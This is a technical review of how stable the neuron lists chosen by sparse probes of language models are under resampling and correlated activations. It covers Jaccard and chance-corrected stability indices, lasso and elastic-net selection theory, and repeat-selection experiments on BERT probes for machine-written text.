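# Stability of Selected Neuron Sets in Sparse Probing under Resampling and Correlated Activations

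## What a list of selected neurons claims and how its stability is measured

Sparse probing is a method for finding where a neural network represents a concept or behaviour. A researcher runs labelled examples through a trained network and records its activations, the numerical values of its internal units for each example. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label using only a few of those units, and reports these units, often between one and a hundred, as the place where the network represents the concept. Such neuron lists exist for parts of speech, programming languages, AI-written text and hallucination, among other things.

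A neuron list is selected by a statistical procedure from a finite sample, so a second run can return a different list. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model from Google. They asked the model 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a probe to distinguish the two groups using scores for 348,160 neurons, and the probe selected nine. On held-out questions it reached an AUROC of 0.811 (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). An independent repeat gave almost the same AUROC, 0.820, and a list of ten neurons. The team then refitted the repeat's probe on five resampled versions of its training data. On average, two of the resulting lists shared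 a little under two thirds of their neurons.

### Neurons and selectors

The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use it only for the units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, measured just after a nonlinear function is applied. Because that function acts on each unit separately, there is some reason to expect a concept to line up with a single unit. Other researchers use the word for any coordinate of a hidden state, the vector that passes from layer to layer, where that reason does not apply. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) use this broader sense, joining the 768-number hidden states from all 12 layers of the language model BERT to get 9,216 "neurons" per text.

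A selector is the rule that turns activations and labels into a list of neurons. The simplest one ranks neurons by mean difference, which is a neuron's average activation on positive examples minus its average on negative examples, and keeps the k neurons with the largest differences. It scores each neuron separately, so it can select two neurons that carry the same information.

An L1 probe looks at all neurons jointly. It is a logistic regression that picks weights w to minimise

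Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where xᵢ holds the activations for example i and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. The penalty on absolute weights pushes most of them to exactly zero, and the neurons with non-zero weights form the list. The regularization strength λ is inversely proportional to the setting C in scikit-learn, the usual software, so a smaller C means a shorter list. The researcher sets C and the data then determine the length.

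A k-sparse probe instead limits the list to k neurons by allowing at most k non-zero weights. Finding the best k neurons among d is a hard combinatorial problem, and exact solvers are practical only for small k. For larger k, Gurnee and colleagues train a probe, drop the neurons with the smallest weights, retrain, and repeat.

These selectors differ little in accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues compared five of them on more than 100 labels and seven models, using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With eight neurons, their average scores ranged from 0.886 to 0.906. Even eight randomly chosen neurons reached 0.755.

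### Detection, localization and dedicated units

Three different claims can travel with one neuron list, and a repeat run bears on each of them differently.

The detection claim is that the selected neurons together predict the label. It can be tested by measuring accuracy on held-out examples. If a second run selects entirely different neurons that predict the label just as well, the detection claim still holds.

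The stronger claim, localization, is that the signal is in these neurons rather than in others. This claim depends on which neurons are selected, so the natural test is to repeat the selection and compare the lists. Cavus and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the two claims separately, because a highly predictive list may not be the only one. Even a perfectly stable list does not prove localization. Suppose neuron B is a slightly noisier copy of neuron A. With enough data, an L1 probe will select A every time and never B, yet a probe that used B would do nearly as well. Stability rules out sampling noise as the reason A is on the list, but leaves open whether the network itself relies on A.

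A dedicated neuron responds to one concept and little else. Repeating the selection on similar data hardly tests whether a neuron is dedicated, because its responses to other concepts only show up on text that the probing data leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound phrases such as "social security" and found many single neurons that separated a phrase almost perfectly from phrases sharing one of its words. On a much wider body of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Either kind of neuron could be selected in every resample.

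Gurnee and colleagues' best candidates for dedicated units respond to a whole context, such as French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, setting one such neuron to zero raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% and left other contexts nearly unaffected. But their French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and they consider it extremely difficult to prove that any neuron has only one role.

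### What can change between two runs

"The same neurons came back" means little until one knows what the second run changed.

- The sample. The second run uses other examples from the same source, for instance a random half or a bootstrap sample (a draw with replacement). Disagreement here is sampling noise. How much data the runs share makes a big difference: in five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets from the same split have three quarters of their examples in common. An appendix to *RACE* (2026), a paper on scoring neurons in language models, compares lists from part of a set of 378 coding problems with lists from the whole set. With 100 problems the top 1% of feed-forward neurons already overlapped at 0.82. But those 100 problems are also among the 378, and the overlap has to reach 1 as the subset grows.
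- The dataset. The label stays the same and the source changes, say from trivia to biomedical questions. Disagreement may then reflect noise or a real difference in how the network handles the two kinds of question. Telling them apart requires knowing how much two lists from one source disagree.
- The seed. Blicharz and Grunwald use three seeds, which reshuffle the examples among folds, so this is sample variation under another name. A seed that touches only the optimizer should matter little for an L1 probe. Its training problem is convex, and a solver that runs to convergence reaches the same minimum loss whatever the seed.
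- The regularization strength or the list length. This is a researcher's choice, so the variation it causes is arbitrary rather than random. In Blicharz and Grunwald's data, the list for recognising text by GPT-4 grew from 18 neurons at C = 0.001 to 283 at C = 0.05.
- The model's own training seed. Two separately trained networks have no shared numbering of neurons, so someone must first match them by behaviour. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this for two language models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, by comparing activations on the same text. The set of matched neurons itself became steadier as the text grew from a thousand tokens to a hundred million, so the matching step adds noise of its own.

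These variations measure different things, so a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. For example, a probe can select the same neurons in every resample of one dataset and select none of them on a new dataset.

### Jaccard similarity and its chance level

Most comparisons in this literature use Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union, which is the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

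J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity J runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. If both lists have length k and share s neurons, then J = s/(2k − s). The five resampled lists in the trivia experiment had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.47, which for lists of equal length corresponds to sharing 64% of the neurons. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to sharing 82%.

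Two lists drawn blindly will also overlap now and then. Fix the first list of k neurons out of d, and draw the second at random. Each neuron in the second list has a chance of k/d of being in the first, so the expected number of shared neurons is k²/d. Putting this into the formula gives

J ≈ (k²/d) / (2k − k²/d) = k/(2d − k)

(The step treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, which causes little error when k is far smaller than d.) Blicharz and Grunwald's lists have around 60 neurons out of 9,216. Two random lists of that size share 0.39 neurons on average, and their Jaccard similarity expected by chance is 60/18,372, or about 0.003.

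With a baseline this low, an overlap can easily be many times above chance. Blicharz and Grunwald built one list for each of the six language models whose text the probe has to recognise, and compared the lists in pairs. The lists for MPT and LLaMA, with 52 and 48 neurons, share one neuron. That is four times chance, but about 24% of random pairs of lists of those sizes would also share at least one. At the other end, the lists for Cohere and Mistral overlap at 86 times chance, with 21 shared neurons and 65 that appear in only one of the two.

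The inflation gets worse as the network gets larger. Two of the hallucination lists, with ten and four neurons, also share one neuron. Out of 348,160 candidates, that is roughly 8,700 times the expected overlap, and Cavus and colleagues label it significant. Blind drawing from the whole network would rarely produce this overlap, but it is a poor model of an unstable selector, because even a very erratic selector picks among neurons related to the label. For text by MPT, Blicharz and Grunwald found 784 neurons that each separate it from human writing fairly well on their own. Two random lists of 60 from that pool would have a Jaccard of about 0.04, twelve times the official chance level, even though the draws favor no neuron within the pool.

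### Where Jaccard misleads

The score is coarse for short lists. Two lists of 8 that share 6 neurons score 6/10 = 0.6, two that share 7 score 0.78, and no score in between is possible. Swapping one neuron in a list of 80 lowers the score by only about 0.02. Cavus and colleagues treat a mean Jaccard below 0.7 as a warning sign, so one swapped neuron is acceptable in a list of 8 but not in a list of 4.

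Two lists of very different lengths have a low Jaccard index even when one contains the other. Blicharz and Grunwald compared their L1 lists with a ranking of neurons by individual AUROC. For GPT-4 text, the L1 list averaged 74 neurons, the AUROC list averaged 491, and the Jaccard index was 0.127. They conclude that the two methods select largely non-overlapping neurons, but this seems wrong for GPT-4. If the AUROC list contained all 74 L1 neurons, the index would still be only 74/491, or 0.15. Given the average lengths, an index of 0.127 means that the lists share about 64 neurons, or roughly 86% of the L1 list, whereas chance would give four.

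Two empty lists of neurons are identical, so they get a stability score of 1, which is meaningless. With 500 texts and C = 0.005, the L1 probe selected no neurons for any of the six generators, and the table of stability scores shows 1.0. Blicharz and Grunwald mark these cells as degenerate and require at least 50 neurons when they choose C. Without such a minimum, tuning a probe for maximum stability can lead to a penalty so strong that no neurons are selected. Maximizing stability can also favor short lists that aren't empty. For GPT-2 text, with 7,500 examples, the Jaccard score was 0.932 for lists of about 14 neurons, 0.676 for 103 and 0.489 for 505. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without the list length.

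Overlap also depends on how many lists go into the comparison. Adding a list can never enlarge the intersection or shrink the union, so the overlap across ten lists is never higher than the overlap between any two of them. For example, there might be ten core neurons and ten runs, where each run misses a different core neuron and selects one stray neuron that no other run selects. Any two lists then share 8 of their 10 neurons, which gives a pairwise Jaccard of 0.67. The overlap across all ten lists is zero, because each core neuron appears in only nine of them. Reports of "low overlap over ten seeds" and "0.67 on average" can therefore come from the same experiment.

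### Indices that correct for chance

In 2007 Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed subtracting the expected overlap directly. For two lists of length k that share r out of d candidates, the index is

I = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d) = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Kuncheva's consistency index equals 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones, whatever their length. In her example, two lists of three are chosen from ten candidates and share two, which gives (20 − 9)/21, or 0.52. The uncorrected Jaccard index is biased in such small problems because it rises towards 1 as the lists grow to include most of the candidates, even if the selection is random.

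Kuncheva's index needs lists of equal length, which an L1 probe does not deliver. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 published measures against five requirements, among them that the measure accept lists of any length and that random selection give a constant value. None met all five. Jaccard failed only the correction for chance. Their replacement starts from p_f, the share of the M runs that select neuron f, and can be written as

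Φ = 1 − Σ_f s_f² / (k̄(1 − k̄/d)), with s_f² = (M/(M − 1)) · p_f(1 − p_f)

where k̄ is the average list length. The sum is small when each neuron is in nearly all the lists or nearly none, and the denominator is the value that sum would have on average under random selection. In the example with ten core neurons, each core neuron and each stray one contributes 0.1, so the sum is 2. With k̄ = 10 and d = 9,216, Φ comes to 0.80. When all lists have the same length, Φ equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs. It also comes with confidence intervals, which matter when a study has only five resamples. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a rough scale from research on agreement between human raters: above 0.75 is excellent and below 0.40 is poor.

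For neuron lists, the chance correction does very little. With a few dozen neurons out of thousands, k²/d is close to zero, and Φ is nearly the average fraction of neurons that two runs share, which is 8 out of 10 in the example. This makes Φ easier to interpret than Jaccard, and it also handles L1 lists of varying length. But like Jaccard, it only compares neuron indices. If a second run replaces a neuron with one whose activations rise and fall almost in step with it, both measures treat the replacement as a complete mismatch, just as they would an unrelated neuron.

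## Why finite samples and correlated activations change the list

A selector can swap one neuron for another because sampling variation shifts their scores, or because the two neurons are nearly indistinguishable. Both effects can be derived with a few lines of algebra for the two most common selectors, ranking by mean difference and the L1 probe. Correlation between neurons harms these selectors in different ways.

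### Ranking by mean difference

Take two neurons, A and B, and a probing set with n positive and n negative examples. Within each class both neurons have variance 1, and their activations have correlation ρ. Each neuron's score is the difference between two class means with variance 1/n each, so it has variance 2/n. Because both scores come from the same examples, their errors have covariance 2ρ/n. The estimated gap between the scores therefore has variance

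Var(s_A − s_B) = 2/n + 2/n − 2 · (2ρ/n) = 4(1 − ρ)/n

Suppose the true scores of A and B are 1.00 and 0.95, and ρ is 0.5. With 100 examples per class, the standard deviation of the estimated gap is √(2/100), or 0.14, nearly three times the true gap of 0.05. By the normal approximation, B scores higher than A in about 36% of samples. This falls to 13% with 1,000 examples per class and to almost zero with 10,000. The table gives this probability for other correlations.

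| Examples per class | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% | about 0 |

For a fixed gap between two neurons' scores, correlation makes their ranking more reliable because fluctuations the neurons share cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

In a real network, though, the gap is unlikely to stay fixed, because highly correlated neurons tend to have similar scores. Suppose B's activation is ρ times A's plus independent noise that brings the variance back to 1. B's true score is then ρ times A's. As ρ approaches 1, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ, but the noise in the estimated gap shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − ρ). With a true score of 1 for A and 100 examples per class, B outranks A in 6% of samples at ρ = 0.9, 31% at 0.99 and 44% at 0.999. If two neurons have the same true score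 without being identical, each is equally likely to rank higher, whatever the sample size.

Most of these flips are harmless, since a swap between ranks 3 and 4, for example, leaves the list unchanged. Flips matter at the cut-off, where thousands of candidates can have similar scores. Suppose the true scores near the cut-off are 0.002 apart, which gives D = 500 neurons per unit of score, and a researcher keeps every neuron above a fixed score in two independent samples. A neuron's two estimates differ by noise with standard deviation 2/√n, so about 0.8 · D/√n neurons on each list are missing from the other. That is about 13 neurons with 1,000 examples per class and 4 with 10,000. Because this number falls only with the square root of the sample size, the list keeps changing even when there are more than enough examples to reliably order any particular pair of neurons with a gap of 0.05.

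### The L1 penalty with two correlated neurons

Correlation does much more damage to the list of an L1 probe. The effect is easiest to work out for the lasso, which is linear regression with the same penalty on absolute weights. With two neurons standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, the lasso minimises

½ · mean of (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂|)

Let c₁ and c₂ be the neurons' covariances with the label, both positive with c₁ the larger, and let ρ be the correlation between the neurons. Lower the penalty λ from a high value. Neuron 1 enters the list first, once λ falls below c₁. Its weight grows until the gain from a little more weight, c₁ − w₁, equals the cost λ, which gives w₁ = c₁ − λ. Neuron 2 can now reduce only the error that neuron 1 leaves over, and its covariance with that error is c₂ − ρw₁, or c₂ − ρ(c₁ − λ). It enters only if this exceeds λ. Rearranging, neuron 2 stays out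 as long as

λ > (c₂ − ρc₁)/(1 − ρ)

If c₁ = 0.50, c₂ = 0.48 and ρ = 0.9, the threshold is (0.48 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.30. For any penalty between 0.30 and 0.50, the list contains only neuron 1, although neuron 2 has almost the same covariance with the label. If the two covariances are swapped, it contains only neuron 2. The two lists have a Jaccard similarity of 0, although the two probes predict almost equally well.

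With equal numbers of positive and negative examples and labels of ±1, the estimated covariances come out in the wrong order in about 26% of samples of 200 examples and about 8% of samples of 1,000.

The list can also change without a swap. Dividing by 1 − ρ multiplies any error in c₂ by ten, so if the estimate moves from 0.48 to 0.49, neuron 2 enters at a penalty of 0.40 instead of 0.30. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of this entry point is about 0.14, so for a wide range of penalties, whether the list has one neuron or two depends on the sample.

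Lowering the penalty until both neurons enter still leaves their weights unequal. At λ = 0.20 the weights are 0.25 and 0.05. A third neuron, uncorrelated with the other two and whose covariance with the label is only 0.27, would get a weight of 0.07, so ranking neurons by probe weight would place it above neuron 2.

An actual L1 probe uses the logistic loss, for which the thresholds have no such simple form. With standardized neurons and balanced ±1 labels, it still selects the neuron with the largest mean difference first, because a neuron's covariance with the label is half its mean difference. The selectors can choose different neurons from the second one on.

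Suppose a network contains ten near-copies of one informative neuron. Ranking by mean difference gives all ten about the same score, so they tend to enter or leave the list together, and a short list may contain nothing else. Their order matters only if the cut-off falls among them. At a strong penalty, the L1 probe keeps one or two of the ten, and small variations in the sample determine which. Its list covers more kinds of information in fewer neurons, but the choice among the copies is arbitrary.

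The accuracy of the two selectors roughly fits this picture. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applied Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probing setup to data in which several concepts occur together. Selecting neurons by L1 weight gave more accurate probes when the list was very short, and mean difference generally overtook it between five and ten neurons. This would make sense if redundant neurons take up places on a short list that other neurons could use better, but help average out noise on a longer one. The comparison measured accuracy but did not test whether resampling would select the same neurons.

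### How correlated activations are

How often a real probe faces this choice depends on how many neurons have close substitutes. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of this in the language models BERT and XLNet, reported in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They treated every coordinate of a hidden state as a neuron, which gives 9,984 neurons per model (768 coordinates in each of 13 layers, counting the embedding layer).

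For the general analysis, they ran about 44,000 words of annotated English text through each model and computed the correlation r between every pair of neurons. They used 1 − |r| as the distance between two neurons, so strongly negative correlations also count as similarity. Hierarchical clustering then merged groups of neurons as long as the average distance between their members stayed below a threshold. They kept one random neuron from each cluster, trained classifiers on these neurons for 11 language tasks, and compared their accuracy with that of classifiers trained on all 9,984 neurons.

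At a threshold of 0.7 they could remove 85% of BERT's neurons, and average accuracy went from 88.3% to 88.2%. They report 92% for XLNet, but that average isn't comparable with BERT's because it covers only the four word-level tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging. Over all 11 tasks XLNet's figure is also about 85%, and on the four word-level tasks BERT's is also 92%.

These percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they appear. Because the distance is 1 − |r|, a threshold of 0.7 merges groups whose average correlation is only about 0.3, which is too weak for the neurons to be copies. Stricter thresholds give better evidence of near-duplicates. A threshold of 0.1, which requires an average correlation of about 0.9, reduces BERT's 9,984 neurons to 8,072, about a fifth fewer. A threshold of 0.3, or a correlation of about 0.7, reduces them to 4,935, about half. The steady accuracy also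 doesn't prove that neurons within a cluster are interchangeable, since a classifier with 1,500 neurons picked without clustering might also do well.

Still, a fifth of the neurons having a near-copy elsewhere is enough to disturb an L1 probe. At the 0.3 threshold, about 95% of the clusters lay within one layer or in adjacent layers, probably because each transformer layer adds an update to the hidden state and leaves much of it unchanged, so a coordinate in layer 5 resembles the same coordinate in layer 6. A probe that reads all layers at once, like the one Blicharz and Grunwald trained on BERT, has many such pairs among its inputs, and can easily select a coordinate from one layer in one sample and the same coordinate from the next layer in another.

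Newer work on larger models also finds redundancy among layers, but most of it does not measure neurons. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) found that, in the upper half of OLMo-2, most layers' hidden states were close to linear combinations of a few others. For neurons within one layer, *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) used the pairwise correlation analysis of Dalvi and colleagues but counted two neurons as redundant only above |r| = 0.8, a far stricter threshold than the one behind the 85% figure.

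Average correlations among feed-forward neurons seem modest. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of about 0.24 between neurons selective for the same semantic role, such as who did something or to whom, and about 0.10 between neurons selective for different roles. A minority of pairs could still be correlated at 0.9, and the average understates how strongly neurons depend on each other because positive and negative correlations cancel. Selecting from these neurons probably yields fewer near-copies than selecting from hidden states that span several layers, but the selected neurons are still unlikely to be independent.

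### When the lasso finds the true set

More data does not always cure the problem. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso selects the right variables as the sample grows. They assume that the response is a linear combination of q variables plus independent noise and that every other variable has a weight of exactly zero. Let C₁₁ hold the correlations among the q relevant variables and C₂₁ the correlations of the irrelevant variables with the relevant ones. Their "irrepresentable condition" requires, for every irrelevant variable,

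|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1

where β₁ holds the true weights. To compute the left-hand side, predict the irrelevant variable from the relevant ones by linear regression, flip the sign of each coefficient whose variable has a negative true weight, and add the coefficients up. If the total stays below 1 in absolute value, with a margin, the lasso picks exactly the right variables with a probability that approaches 1, provided the penalty follows a suitable schedule. If the total exceeds 1 for some irrelevant variable, no choice of penalty makes the probability approach 1.

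Their smallest example of failure has three variables. The response depends on x₁ and x₂, which are independent. The third variable, x₃, is irrelevant but equals ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ plus some noise. If the true weights are 2 and 3, the total for x₃ is ⅔ + ⅔ = 4/3, and in a simulation with 1,000 samples the lasso selected x₃ first and never dropped it. If the true weights are −2 and 3, the total is −⅔ + ⅔ = 0 and the lasso can recover the right pair. The activations are the same in both cases, so whether the list is right depends on the signs of the relevant neurons' weights as well as the correlations among neurons.

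With only two variables, the condition holds at any correlation below 1. If neuron 1 alone drove the label, the lasso could therefore leave out neuron 2 given enough data, even at ρ = 0.9. In the earlier two-neuron example, however, neuron 2's covariance with the label is 0.48, more than the 0.45 that its correlation with neuron 1 would produce. So both neurons have nonzero true weights, 0.36 and 0.16, and a penalty above 0.30 makes the lasso drop neuron 2.

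Activations may not satisfy the assumptions. Exact sparsity is doubtful because it would mean that, once a handful of neurons are known, thousands of others add nothing to the prediction of the label. Researchers usually run a probe because they do not know whether this is true. They also cannot check the condition directly, since calculating it requires the true set.

The correlations also look unfavorable. Zhao and Yu show that the condition is guaranteed if all correlations stay below 1/(2q − 1). For a true set of ten neurons, that bound is about 0.053, and the average correlation among the role-selective neurons is already several times higher. Some strongly correlated designs exceed the bound and still meet the condition. Zhao and Yu tested how often random correlation matrices meet it. With 8 variables, one of them relevant, every matrix did. With 256 variables, 19.5% did when 32 were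 relevant, and none of 1,000 did when 64 were relevant. Activations differ from random matrices, but the probe selects from thousands of neurons, any one of which can break the condition.

Pairwise correlations can also fail to reveal a violation of the irrepresentable condition, because the condition depends on how well several neurons together predict another. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear combination of a few other heads accurately approximates the activations of an attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between words in a transformer layer. If neurons behave similarly, many irrelevant ones are easy to represent as combinations of others. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states that language model activations violate the irrepresentable condition. However,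 that paper studies correlations between the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sparse combinations of those directions, so its result only suggests that neurons violate the condition too.

A probe can predict well and still select the wrong neurons. In *High-dimensional regression in practice*, a simulation study of 2,394 scenarios, Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) point out that consistent selection needs much stronger conditions than consistent prediction, and a larger penalty. The penalty with the best cross-validated accuracy can therefore let in many false positives. A researcher who sets C by held-out accuracy has tuned the probe for the detection claim, but may then report its neuron list as evidence for localization. Cavus and colleagues conclude that sparse probes on correlated activations should return non-unique neuron lists.

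### The elastic net's grouping bound

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, addressed the arbitrary choice among copies by adding a penalty on squared weights to the lasso's penalty on absolute weights. The squared penalty is larger for one large weight than for two weights of half the size, so the elastic net tends to spread weight over correlated variables.

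If two neurons are exactly identical, the lasso has no unique solution. It can split their combined weight in any proportion at the same cost, including all on one and none on the other. With any squared penalty, the two weights must be equal. For neurons that are merely similar, Zou and Hastie prove a bound on the difference between their weights:

|β̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ| / |y|₁ ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

Here λ₂ is the strength of the squared penalty, ρ is the correlation between the neurons and |y|₁ is the sum of the absolute labels. The theorem assumes squared-error loss, standardized neurons, a centered label and two estimated weights of the same sign. Zhou (2013), in *On grouping effect of elastic net*, showed that the same estimate holds when the signs differ.

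Activations meet these assumptions fairly well. Researchers can standardize them, and the argument carries over to the logistic loss because it uses only the equations that the weights satisfy at the minimum. The bound above is weak, however, because |y|₁ grows with every example. Replacing |y|₁ with the Euclidean length of y tightens it. The difference between two weights is then at most √(2(1 − ρ)) times the largest weight that the squared penalty allows, which is 45% at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. The guarantee is therefore strong only for near-copies.

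In the two-neuron example, the second penalty affects the list as if the correlation were ρ/(1 + λ₂) instead of ρ. With λ₂ = 1, the effective correlation drops from 0.9 to 0.45, and neuron 2 enters at a penalty of 0.46 instead of 0.30. At any penalty below 0.46, the list has both neurons, whichever one the sample favors. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of the entry point falls from 0.14 to about 0.03. At λ = 0.20, the weights are 0.11 and 0.09, compared with 0.25 and 0.05 for the lasso.

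As λ₂ grows without limit, the effective correlation goes to zero and the elastic net scores each neuron by its own covariance with the label. Zou and Hastie note that the elastic net therefore connects the lasso to one-at-a-time scoring. For standardized neurons and balanced classes, scoring in this limit is equivalent to ranking by mean difference.

Selecting correlated neurons more stably makes the lists longer. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that the elastic net left more than 200 features active per input, and tested the plain L1 penalty at about 22. Simulations by Wang and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off. Among the seven methods they compared, the elastic net did well at finding true variables when the variables were highly correlated, while other methods kept false positives lower.

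### Why a sparse method cannot be uniformly stable

In general, a better algorithm cannot remove the conflict between short lists and steady results. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that no learning algorithm can be both sparse and uniformly stable. Uniform stability means that removing any one training example changes the algorithm's loss on any possible test example only slightly, by an amount that shrinks as the training set grows. For example, the lasso is sparse but not uniformly stable, and regression with a squared penalty is uniformly stable but not sparse.

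A rough version of the argument for the lasso uses a dataset in which every neuron appears twice, as an original and a copy, plus one example on which the originals are all zero, the copies are active and the label is zero. With this example in the training set, the lasso can put its weight on the originals and predict the example perfectly. Without it, the originals and copies are indistinguishable, so putting all the weight on the copies is an equally good solution, but one that can be badly wrong on the removed example. The error does not shrink with more data, because one can build such a case for a training set of any size.

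The theorem is a worst-case result that relies on a dataset built to exploit exact duplicates, which are rare among neurons. It also concerns the loss on a single test example, not the overlap between two lists. It therefore rules out a general guarantee of stability but does not predict that a given L1 probe on a given model will be unstable. The way to find out is to repeat the selection.

### What the optimizer's seed can change

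The variation described so far comes from the data. The optimizer's seed should add little, because training an L1 probe is a convex problem and every converged run reaches the same minimum loss.

L1 probes that reach the same minimum can still have different weights. Because the logistic loss is strictly convex in the probe's predictions, all solutions make identical predictions on the training data and have the same total absolute weight. They can select different neurons only if two different combinations of activations produce those predictions with that same total, as happens when one neuron exactly duplicates another. This has probability zero when activations have continuous values, and adding a squared penalty of any size makes the solution unique. Exact duplicates are therefore one of the few explanations when two converged L1 probes on the same data select different neurons.

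Early stopping is a more common source of instability. Dalvi and colleagues trained their logistic probes, with both penalties, for 10 passes over the data in batches of 128. After so few passes, the weights may still depend on their starting values and the order of the batches, and so may a ranking of neurons by weight. Correlated neurons make this worse because moving weight from one neuron to its near-copy barely changes the loss, so training is slow to settle how the weight is split between them. Two runs can have practically the same loss but very different weights.

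Near a tipping point, a solver's finite precision can change the list, even if the solver runs for a long time. In the two-neuron example, at a penalty of exactly 0.30, the smallest rounding error determines whether neuron 2 gets a tiny weight or none. *When can you trust feature selection?* (2023) gives an algorithm that computes a lasso list and certifies it as correct. The algorithm reads the data with increasing precision and stops only when the distance to the nearest dataset with a different list is larger than the remaining error. It needs more precision the closer the data are to a point where the list changes, and it never stops if the data are exactly at that point. Most software doesn't certify its list and reports whichever weights are non-zero when it stops.

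The convexity argument fails for probes with hidden layers. It also fails for k-sparse probes that use a heuristic to search for the best k neurons, since the search may stop at different sets.

A seed can also change the list by changing the folds a researcher uses to choose the regularization strength. New folds can lead to a different C even though the final probe trains on the same examples. In the two-neuron example, lowering the penalty from 0.35 to 0.25 is enough to add a neuron to the list.

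## Selecting again on data from the same source

Blicharz and Grunwald ran the most detailed repeat-selection experiment on a real model. They kept BERT's weights frozen, so two lists of selected neurons can differ only because of the texts or the selection settings. The texts come from RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine writing. For each of six text generators, they took 3,750 human texts and 3,750 generated ones and trained a separate probe to tell the two apart.

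### Fifteen lists per generator

Five-fold cross-validation splits the 7,500 texts into five parts and trains on four, leaving out a different part each time. Blicharz and Grunwald did this for three shuffles of the texts, which gave 15 training sets of 6,000 texts per generator. On each one they standardized the 9,216 neurons, fitted an L1 probe at C = 0.005, and recorded the neurons with non-zero weights.

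| Text by | Mean list length | Mean Jaccard | Neurons in at least 12 of 15 lists | Neurons in any list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74 | 0.763 | 60 | 106 |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 0.670 | 60 | 146 |
| MPT | 61 | 0.740 | 52 | 94 |
| Mistral | 58 | 0.724 | 45 | 99 |
| LLaMA | 64 | 0.756 | 48 | 91 |
| Cohere | 72 | 0.749 | 62 | 113 |

For lists of equal length, these Jaccard values mean that two runs share between 80% and 87% of their neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald call the selection highly stable. The overlap is 150 to 230 times that of random lists, so the selection is far from arbitrary.

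A researcher who runs the probe once and publishes the result will typically report some neurons that are not selected consistently. An average list for GPT-2 text has 85 neurons, but only 60 neurons passed the test of appearing in 12 of the 15 lists. At least 25 neurons on a typical list, or 29%, therefore fail the test. For Cohere, the best case, at least 14% fail. The researcher cannot tell from a single run which neurons these are.

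### Sample size, penalty and empty lists

Blicharz and Grunwald also repeated the selection over a grid of six values of C and six sample sizes, with 15 random draws of texts for each combination. For GPT-4 text at C = 0.005, the mean Jaccard similarity rose from 0.433 with 1,000 texts to 0.617 with 3,500 and 0.751 with 7,500. Weakening the penalty by raising C lowered the similarity. With 7,500 texts, it was 0.681 at C = 0.01 and 0.535 at C = 0.05, while the average number of selected neurons grew from 80 to 123 and then 283. For the other five generators, the similarity at C = 0.05 was between 0.44 and 0.54.

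The effect of sample size is hard to interpret because, at a fixed C, adding texts also weakens the penalty. An L1 probe sums the loss over all N examples, but its penalty on the weights does not grow with N, so the penalty's relative strength depends on the product C·N. With standardized neurons and balanced ±1 labels, the probe selects its first neuron when that neuron's covariance with the label exceeds 2/(C·N).

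This explains the empty lists. With 500 texts and C = 0.005, the threshold is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The covariance cannot exceed 1, and no neuron in BERT reaches 0.8 for any of the six generators. With 1,000 texts, the threshold falls to 0.4, and the lists have between two and nine neurons on average.

In 42 of the grid's 216 cells, the similarity is 1.0 because every list is empty. Cells where almost every list is empty are more misleading, because their scores look like real measurements. For GPT-4 text with 3,500 texts and C = 0.001, the similarity is 0.867 and the average list length rounds to zero. That score results if all but one of the 15 draws select nothing, since 91 of the 105 pairs of lists then match perfectly.

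Comparing cells with the same C·N separates the effect of more data from the effect of a longer list. Four cells for GPT-4 text have C·N = 10, and their lists average 29, 29, 29 and 28 neurons. The similarity in these cells was 0.254 with 500 texts, 0.356 with 1,000, 0.510 with 2,000 and 0.692 with 5,000. Lists were much more stable with more texts, but part of the improvement comes from how the draws were made.

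### How overlapping samples make lists look steadier

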